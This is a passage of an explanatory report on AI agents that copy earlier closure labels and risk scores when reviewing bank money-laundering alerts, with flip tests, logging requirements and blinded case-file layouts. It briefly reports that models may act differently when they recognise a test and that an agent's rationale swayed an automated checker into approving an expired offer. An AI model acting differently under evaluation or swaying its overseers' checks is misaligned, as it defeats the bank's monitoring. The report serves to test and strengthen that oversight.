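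The wrong closure label makes the agent miss 40 suspicious alerts that it would otherwise have caught. To judge how much this matters, the bank has to weight this count by how often closures are wrong in practice.

At the invented bank, 40 of the 9,350 closed alerts are suspicious. At the rates in the table, the label would stop the agent from escalating 16 of those 40 and about 466 harmless alerts. Only 3.3% of the alerts it stopped the agent from escalating would be suspicious. If the bank wants the agent to escalate only alerts with at least a 1 in 10 chance of being suspicious, the agent was right to give the label that much weight.

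If the closures instead came from an analyst who closed all 10,000 alerts unread, the label would stop the agent from escalating 80 suspicious alerts and 490 harmless ones, so 14% of the alerts it no longer escalated would be suspicious. An agent that responds to the label the same way as before is now anchored, because the label is less informative.

The bank can do the same calculation for escalations. With the original reviewer, the "previously escalated" label would add about 19 suspicious alerts and 98 harmless ones to the agent's escalations. About 16% of the additions would be suspicious, so relying on the label would be reasonable here too.

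These calculations assume that the agent spots the first reviewer's mistakes as easily as other suspicious alerts. Those mistakes are probably harder to spot, because the same well-disguised customers tend to fool both the reviewer and the agent. Cases written for a test may also be clearer than real ones, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

### Changing the evidence that the agent cites

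Torres and colleagues built a related check into a system that reviews alerts. Their agent has to cite numbered items of evidence for its claims. The system then changes the evidence and runs the agent again, in one of two ways:

- It removes an important item that the agent cited, to see whether the agent stops citing it and adjusts its reasons or decision.
- It looks for a small, plausible change to the facts that would reverse the disposition, such as a lower-risk counterparty or a shorter time window. A set of rules or a scoring model has to confirm that the change matters.

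Torres and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions.

| Version | Responded properly when evidence was removed | Found a valid change that reversed the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 39% | 28% |
| With retrieved evidence | 57% | 41% |
| With retrieved evidence and the checks | 76% | 58% |

The full system also caught 75% of the suspicious alerts, and 53% of its escalations were correct. Both figures were slightly higher than without the checks.

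The data are synthetic. Most come from SynthAML, a set of 20,000 alerts generated from a statistical model of one bank's confidential records, and the rest come from a simulator. Torres and colleagues don't name the language models they used or give margins of error. The paper also lacks the section on the checking procedure that they refer readers to, so another team couldn't repeat the test exactly.

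The removal check has a bigger weakness as a test for copied labels, because it starts from the evidence the agent cites. In the worked example, 41 of the 50 rationales that followed the closure label didn't name it. The check wouldn't remove the label in those cases, so it would miss most of the copying. In a flip test, the bank chooses what to remove, so it can remove the label even when the agent doesn't cite it.

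The scoring model could also reintroduce the old labels. If a bank trained it on past dispositions, the system would accept changes that fit them and reject the rest.

Torres and colleagues also propose a useful control, which is to make changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering equivalent transactions, and check that the decision stays the same. Their results table doesn't include the outcome of this control. A bank could add it to a flip test with one more run.

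### The same decision by different routes

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested how much reaching the same decision every time shows about an agent's reliability. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 invented cases. Half were transaction alerts for the agent to dismiss, investigate or escalate, and half were errors in financial data.

His measure is the share of runs that match the most common result, so two matching runs out of three score 67%. The table gives the averages.

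| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names and order of the tools used | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, order, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33%, so the last row shows that the agents rarely took exactly the same steps. Some of the differences are trivial, such as different wording in a note to a human reviewer.

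In one of the data-error cases, Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time. In two runs, its search for earlier fixes found a record of 50 earlier cases that had all ended in escalation. In the other run, it worded the search slightly differently and found nothing. The wording of the search therefore determined whether the agent saw the earlier labels.

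The decision was the same in all three runs, so the label may not have mattered there. But a flip test on such an agent could put a label in the history that the agent never sees. The bank should check which labelled runs retrieved the label. How often the agent follows the label across all runs estimates the effect in daily work, and how often it does so in runs where it saw the label shows how strongly it responds.

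Repeating a decision doesn't make it correct either. Khatchadourian also tested two automatic gates that decide whether a banking assistant may take an action. He gave each gate 108 invented situations three times. One gate, which picks from a fixed list of verdicts, repeated itself 98.7% of the time but matched the written rule in only 54.5% of its answers. The other, an ordinary language model, repeated itself 93.1% of the time and matched the rule in 82.6% of its answers.

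Khatchadourian also ran something close to a flip test on a customer-referral offer. When the offer had expired, the fixed-list gate still approved the assistant's request in 18 of 20 runs if it could read the assistant's rationale, but in only 1 of 20 if it couldn't. The language-model gate blocked the request in all 40 runs. This is evidence that an agent's reasons can sway the checker, although it comes from one task that he selected, and removing the rationale also shortened the input, which may have affected the result.

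Khatchadourian invented all of his replay cases, and no outside expert has confirmed the right answers. He also had to drop 30 of the 600 planned runs because one run in a group of three lacked a usable record. The results are good evidence that agreement can hide differences, but they can't show how often this happens in a bank.

### What the log must contain

A bank will want to repeat a flip test when its vendor changes the model or an examiner asks about a particular alert. Its ability to do so depends on what was logged during the original run.

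| What to keep | Why the test needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact text the model received, including its instructions | A label can be anywhere in it, and a small change in wording can alter the result |
| Every tool call in order, with the search terms and the results | Shows whether the agent saw the label, and whether it saw the label before or after the transactions |
| The model version, provider and settings | Following rates change from one version to the next |
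| The reasoning trace where available, the rationale and the disposition | Lets the bank score the text again under a different standard |
| Runs that failed to produce a disposition | Shows which decisions came from the software and not from the model |

The last row matters because software sometimes replaces an unreadable answer with a default decision. Khatchadourian found that an older version of his own program could do this without recording it. If a bank's default were "close", such failures would look like copied closures.

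A log can also look complete when it isn't. Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs and deleted either the first tool call or every tool call. Agreement between repeated runs stayed perfect because the same calls were missing each time. A check for required tools detected the deletions in only half the runs. Comparing each log with a separate record, made by the software that ran the tools, detected all of them. A bank should keep both records, though the comparison would still miss a fault that affected both.

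Recording the model's name may not be enough, because a provider can change the model behind a name. The bank can keep a few frozen alerts and rerun them regularly without changing anything. If the dispositions start to differ more than they did between earlier reruns, the old flip-test results may no longer apply.

Vendors already offer some of these records. Hawk's product page for its *AML Investigative Agent* advertises a log of every action and a snapshot of the data for each alert. Regulators encourage such records but don't yet require them. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, suggests in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when.

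The US bank supervisors' April 2026 guidance doesn't cover AI compliance agents, and it withdrew a 2021 statement on models used for money-laundering compliance. The supervisors plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which supervises US national banks.

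## Which case-file designs reduce copying?

Reasonable evidence supports having the agent record a decision before it sees any upstream label, and adding a separate step that checks each label against the bank's records. The evidence is weaker for instructing the agent to ignore labels or disclose using them, and some of these instructions may do harm. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions, code review, forensic laboratories and breast screening. Nobody appears to have tested the two changes together on bank alerts.

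### Telling the agent what to do with labels

The easiest change is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions. Liu and Gao tested several rewordings on models that accepted false assurances about code. The most promising one presented each assurance as an open question by putting "to verify: the tool reports" before the claim. With false assurances in the notes, DeepSeek's chat model caught 64% of 83 flawed functions. With the new wording, it caught 82%, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance.

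When Liu and Gao repeated the test on new functions, the model went from 38% to 45%. It gained ten functions and lost five, which could easily be chance. The false assurances also did less damage there, so there was less to recover. Even so, Liu and Gao concluded that choosing the best of four strategies on the same functions had exaggerated its benefit. A bank that tries ten prompts on the same 400 alerts and keeps the best one runs the same risk, so it should confirm the result on alerts it has set aside.

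Two other ideas did no better. Telling the model to quote the code before relying on a claim raised detection by 11 points, which was not a clear gain. Printing the relevant line of code beside each claim didn't help at all, even when the line contradicted the claim. Showing the ceramics importer's $40,000 estimate next to "consistent with business" might therefore do little unless something makes the agent compare them.

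Chaughule and colleagues changed their pipeline's structure instead of its prompt because they cite an experiment on numeric anchors in which telling models to ignore the number did not remove its effect. But the prompt also matters, because their judge followed the risk score about half as much once its prompt no longer included an instruction to do so. A bank should at least delete any instruction for its agent to match a score.

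Asking models to disclose hints has a different problem. Mehta (2026, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*) put wrong hints into exam questions for 11 models. One prompt told the model to look for hints, suggested answers and metadata before answering, and to state whether it would follow or ignore them. Another said only that researchers were monitoring its reasoning.

The monitoring notice made no significant difference to how often models mentioned the hints, much as in FACE-Eval. The disclosure instruction had large effects, good and bad, in a comparison of 660 runs:

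| | Ordinary prompt | Disclosure instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that mentioned the hint | 51.4% | 86.4% |
| Answers that followed the wrong hint | 29.5% | 53.2% |
| Correct answers | 43.6% | 27.7% |

Accuracy fell mostly because the model followed hints more often, and every hint was wrong. Mehta suggests that discussing a hint makes it more prominent in the model's reasoning. But the two groups of runs did not use matched questions, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

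Mehta also gave the disclosure instruction with questions that contained no hint, and counted 68.2% of 220 runs as reporting one. That figure is probably too high, because a program searched the answers for words such as "hint", "metadata" and "notice", and would have counted "I notice no hints" as a report. Nobody checked the program's results by hand. The same error could inflate the 86.4%.

The software that assembles a bank's case files can disclose which labels the agent received more reliably than the agent can. It records each label and when the agent received it, so it can attach a list to the rationale, such as a risk score of 0.2, three closure codes and one analyst's note. The list will have no invented or missing labels as long as the software recognises every label. It doesn't show whether any label affected the decision, but it tells the analyst who approves the disposition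 what the agent was given.

### Hiding labels from the agent

Hiding a label from an agent prevents the agent from copying it. Chaughule and colleagues tested this with a blind-first version of their Bitcoin pipeline. They removed every score from the judge's prompt, along with any field that revealed the answer, and ran the rule about high-scoring wallets separately. If the judge and the rule disagreed, or the cited clauses didn't support a flag, the case went to a person.

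They ran both versions on the same 120 cases with two models as the judge. The table gives the share of runs. "High" and "low" are licit transactions that the detector scored above and below 0.5. Only eight transactions were illicit.

| Judge | Scores | Flags high licit | Flags low licit | Flags illicit | Licit cases sent to a person | Illicit cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
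| Llama 3.1 8B | Visible | 86% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Visible | 57% | 0% | 0% | 57% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hidden | 72% | 37% | 75% | 73% | 100% |

Llama again flagged everything once it couldn't see the scores. Qwen did somewhat better, sending a person all eight illicit transactions but also 73% of the licit ones. At the invented bank, that rate would send people about 7,150 of the 9,800 harmless alerts. Qwen flagged 62% of the licit transactions with links to illicit wallets, against 75% of the illicit ones, but with only eight illicit cases that gap could be chance.

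Qwen also flagged high-scoring licit transactions about twice as often as low-scoring ones, although it couldn't see the scores. Chaughule and colleagues suspected that the evidence revealed the scores, because the agent that collected it had seen them. To check, they trained a simple predictor to guess whether each hidden score was high or low, using 14 features of the evidence bundle's shape and none of its content.

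The predictor reached an AUC of 0.80. Given one high-scoring and one low-scoring case picked at random, it would rank them correctly 80% of the time. Guessing gives 0.50, and the predictor got 0.49 when the researchers shuffled the scores. The most useful signals were the number of wallet lookups, the number of tool errors and whether the investigating agent had run out of steps.

Some of this could happen without a leak. A transaction linked to many wallets may need more lookups and also get a higher score, whatever the investigator knew. Rerunning the investigation without the scores and retraining the predictor would separate the two explanations. One leak is clear without this test, because in 17 of 154 investigations a tool returned fields derived from the correct answers, including the label of the wallet the agent was looking up.

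Blinding therefore has to cover evidence gathering as well as the decision. If the agent that collects the importer's records sees the score of 0.2 and fetches one month of transactions instead of twelve, a second agent that never sees the score will still have only that month to judge the importer on. The bank can hide the labels from both agents, or have software fetch the same records for every alert that a given rule triggers.

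Permanently hiding a label also removes the useful information it carried. Liu and Gao found that deleting all the assurances from their notes did not reduce the damage from false ones, and where the notes were true, the model caught 10 points fewer flaws. In a bank, an old note that an analyst matched a season's deposits to sales receipts could be the best evidence in the file. The case file should keep the receipts visible as a fact and show the conclusion drawn from them later.

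### Checking what a label claims

The best result in Liu and Gao's study came from checking the tool's claims in a separate call before the main audit. This call gave the model a function's code and a numbered list of the claims. For each claim, the model had to quote the line of code that settled it and answer "confirmed", "refuted" or "unclear". The model then audited the function with the confirmed claims, the unclear ones marked as such, and the refuted ones in a list headed as contradicted by the code.

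The researchers used a set of functions reserved for development to compare this with three variations. The table gives the change in how many flawed functions DeepSeek's chat model caught when the notes contained false assurances.

| What the model received | Change |
|---|---|
| Refuted claims listed as contradicted | +13 points |
| Refuted claims silently removed | +6 points |
| The notes only after it had given a first verdict | +5 points |
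| A first verdict, then the checked notes | +6 points |

Removing a false claim helped less than stating that the code contradicted it. A final test of the best-performing version used 300 new pairs of functions, with the hypotheses fixed beforehand. DeepSeek's chat model improved from 54% to 66%, gaining 23 functions and losing 6, and did no worse when the notes were true. The share of its answers that disputed a note doubled.

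For Qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points, from 78% to 84%, and detection with true notes fell by 5 points. Both changes could be due to chance. Qwen-plus didn't dispute more notes after the checking step than before, so it seems to have made less use of the results. The method has clearly worked for one of the two models.

An alert needs one extra step because a note such as "consistent with business" isn't a list of claims. A person or another model call has to work out what must be true for the note to be right.

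| What "consistent with business" implies | Record to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The importer's buyers pay in cash | Customer profile | Confirmed |
| The amount of cash is normal for this customer | Deposits and the account-opening estimate | Contradicted: $76,500 in 15 days, against $40,000 a month |
| The increase is seasonal | The same weeks in earlier years | Unclear: one year of records can't establish a yearly pattern |
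| There is an innocent reason for keeping every deposit below $10,000 | None held by the bank | Unclear |

Splitting the note this way separates the one claim that supports closing the alert from the three that don't. The confirmed claim is the one the agent repeated in its rationale.

A bank's records often lack the information a model needs to check a claim, whereas a code function contains most of it, so more claims will come back unclear than with code. Turning a note into a list of claims can also attribute something to the analyst that they didn't mean. Here, the analyst may have meant only that the importer's customers use cash. Keeping the original note beside the list would let a person spot the difference.

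A bare closure code such as "closed, false positive" needs a different check because it contains no information about the new deposits. The checking step can fetch the old alerts and test whether they involved similar activity. A score of 0.2 is even harder to check, because the bank can't verify it against a record without knowing which facts produced it.

### How people protect a second opinion

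Forensic laboratories have faced the same problem for longer. Fingerprint examiners should study and document the mark from the crime scene before they look at the suspect's print. Forensic scientists call this linear sequential unmasking. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version for other kinds of expert. These experts see only information relevant to the task. They start with the evidence itself, then see the least biasing, most objective and most relevant of the remaining items first.

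The procedure exists because experts change their minds for irrelevant reasons. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. After hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, they changed 17% of their earlier judgements.

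Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, argues that a verifier who knows the original examiner's result will tend to repeat the examiner's errors. In 2024, an Oregon court excluded a firearms examiner's verification because the verifier had known the earlier conclusion. Dror also argues that people can't remove a bias by willpower, which fits the weak results from telling models to be careful.

*Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* found that, in real casework, the odds of two examiners disagreeing about the strength of the evidence were about five times higher when the reviewer didn't know the first examiner's conclusion. If examiners disagreed in 2% of cases when the reviewer knew that conclusion, for example, blind review would raise the rate to about 9%. Open review therefore hid some disagreements, but the comparison doesn't establish which examiner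 was right.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* notes that some forensic scientists object to withholding context because they think it makes decisions more accurate. This objection is stronger in a bank. A confession is irrelevant to whether two fingerprints match, but an earlier review of the same customer is somewhat relevant to a new alert. That is a reason to delay showing the label, as sequential unmasking does, rather than withhold it altogether.

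In breast screening in England, two people read each woman's mammograms, and either can recommend recalling her for more tests. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 1,119,191 women. For about a third of them, the computer system hid the first reader's decision from the second.

When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if the first decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had cleared her, the second recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way. These readers copied recalls but apparently not clearances, the reverse of what many of Liu and Gao's code-reviewing models did. One possible reason is that readers clear about 95% of women, so seeing another clearance adds little information.

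Copying mattered in England because a third reader or a group settles disagreements, and a recall copied from the first reader skips that step. When the first decision was hidden, readers recalled slightly fewer women overall (3.96%, compared with 4.16% when it was visible) and found about as many cancers. Of the women they recalled, 22.1% had cancer, compared with 20.6% when the first decision was visible.

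These differences may be partly due to the screening centres themselves. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, though that blinding can't have affected them. But an analysis limited to six centres that used both methods gave similar results for recall.

Blind reading causes more false alarms when nobody settles the readers' disagreements. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which disagreements were left unsettled. Blind double reading caught 83% of cancers and open double reading caught 76%, but blind reading also led to more biopsies that found nothing harmful, by about 1.2 per 1,000 screenings for each of two types of biopsy. In another Dutch study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, adding a blind second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screenings and recalls from 3.0% to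 3.6%. For every 10,000 women screened, this meant 8 more cancers found and 60 more women recalled.

Liu and Gao also tried having a model decide first, prompted by research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had already made their own decision. The model audited the code without notes, then received the notes and could change its verdict only for a reason it had confirmed in the code. This was the only one of their strategies that made true notes measurably useful, with a gain of about 5 points. It also gained about 5 points when the notes gave false assurances, but that was not a clear improvement.

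Deciding before seeing the labels may therefore not stop a model from changing its decision to match them later. But it leaves the bank with a record of two decisions on every alert, one made without the labels and one made with them, which is close to running a flip test on each case as part of the normal work.

### Does a fresh reviewer help?

A bank might seek independence more cheaply by having a second agent review its agent's work in a new session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code and writing in Korean, each with five planted errors. A Claude model produced the pieces, then reviewed them in either the original conversation or a new one.

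The fresh reviews scored 28.6% on F1, a combined measure of catches and false alarms. Reviews in the original conversation scored 27.1%, but the difference could be due to chance. Asking for a second review in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7%.

The comparison has weaknesses that could hide a real benefit. Most of the fresh reviews in the first round were in English, but the scoring program looked for Korean keywords. The fresh reviewer also didn't see the original request, so two things changed at once.

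Adding a review by a different model helped more. In the first round, two fresh Claude reviews found 64 of the 150 errors, while one Claude review and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The number of errors found also varied a lot between rounds, and 85 was the mixed pair's highest.

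When one model did two fresh reviews, both reviews found about 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. The average was about 41% when different models did the two reviews. If a bank uses one model at both levels of alert review, the second review will probably miss many of the same errors as the first.

Starting a new session removes the earlier conversation, but the labels stay in the case file. An agent that opens an importer's file for the first time and sees "closed, false positive" three times is no more blind to earlier decisions than the previous agent was. To make the second review blind, the bank has to restrict the agent's access to those labels as well as start a new session.

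### A layout for the importer's file

The software controls what the agent can see, because an instruction not to look at the alert history would work only if the agent followed it.

| Step | What the agent or person sees | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | The nine deposits, a year of transactions, the customer profile, the $40,000 estimate and the bank's guidance on structuring | Every query and result |
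| 2. First decision | Nothing new | The disposition, the facts behind it and any missing evidence, locked before step 3 |
| 3. Label checks | A separate model call receives the analyst's note and the old alerts, and tests their claims against the records | Each claim, the record that decides it and the result |
| 4. Second decision | The checked claims, then the closure codes and the risk score | The disposition, with a cited reason for any change |
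| 5. Disagreement | A person receives the facts first, then the rest | The person's decision and reason |

In step 2, the agent might write, "Escalate. Cash deposits totaled $76,500 in 15 days, against an estimate of $40,000 a month. Every deposit was between $7,000 and $10,000. Sales invoices could explain the increase." This decision is based on the facts that the original rationale left out.

Step 3 produces the four results for "consistent with business" and shows whether the old alerts concerned cash. The order in step 4 is based on sequential unmasking. Checked claims come before bare verdicts, and the score comes last because the agent can't examine it.

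The agent can then keep its decision or change it. Three previously closed alerts shouldn't be enough for a change, but a record that an analyst saw receipts for the same deposits last season could be, if the receipts are on file. If the agent changes its decision, the log contains both decisions and the reason for the change, which gives the approving analyst more information than any single rationale could.

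The case goes to a person for a full review if the two decisions differ, or if the first one conflicts with an upstream label. The importer's alert meets the second condition even if the agent's two decisions match, because the file favours closing it and the agent chose to escalate. The person should note a view of the deposits before opening the labels or the agent's decision. Otherwise the person may copy them, as online workers did when they saw GPT-4's suggested themes.

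An earlier closure can still be evidence that an alert is not suspicious. At the invented bank, only about 6% of the alerts that a careful reviewer escalates despite an earlier closure are suspicious, so closing them may be reasonable. The bank should make that choice in a written rule, based on its own figures for how often closures are right. A written rule is easier to adjust than the undisclosed weight a model gives a label, so the bank can change it when analysts are overloaded and closures become less reliable.

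### What the layout costs

Most of the extra work from blind review falls on people. At the invented bank, an agent that judges every closed alert afresh makes about 498 escalations, while one that copies three closures in four makes about 125. If a person reviewed each escalation, the blind version would add about 373 reviews and find 24 more suspicious customers, or one for every 16 extra reviews. At half an hour each, the extra reviews would take roughly 190 hours.

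That estimate is optimistic, since the agent will probably miss some of the well-disguised customers who fooled the first reviewer. The agent also has to be good enough to decide on the facts alone. An agent that behaved like the small Llama model in the Bitcoin test would send every alert to a person, and the bank would gain nothing from it. The bank can test for this beforehand by running the first two steps on past alerts and counting the escalations.

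A cheaper option is to use the full layout on a random tenth of alerts. That would send people about 50 of the 498 disagreements, enough to estimate how often labels change the agent's decisions, but it would miss most of the customers the agent overlooked. The bank could add every repeat alert on a customer to the sample, since those files contain the most labels.

Reviews also take longer. Liu and Gao's checking step doubled the number of model calls, and the importer's layout needs at least three calls, compared with one for a simple review. The extra minutes of computing probably cost little compared with an analyst's time. Building the file takes more work, because somebody has to separate facts from conclusions in old notes, and every tool the agent uses must keep them separate.

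Some useful information will still be hidden during step 1. An analyst's remark that the importer's owner "seemed evasive on the phone" is partly an observation and partly a verdict, so software may hide it when it should have shaped the search for evidence. The agent may also hold too firmly to its first decision and dismiss a label that should have changed it. The bank's log would then show a run of cases in which people agreed with the label and the agent did not.

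The first decision could also raise a legal question about when a US bank's 30 days to report begin. The period starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, and under this layout the file may contain an early "escalate" that a later step reverses. The bank's procedures should state that the first decision is a provisional recommendation, name the step at which the bank reaches its conclusion, and keep the time between the first decision and that step short.
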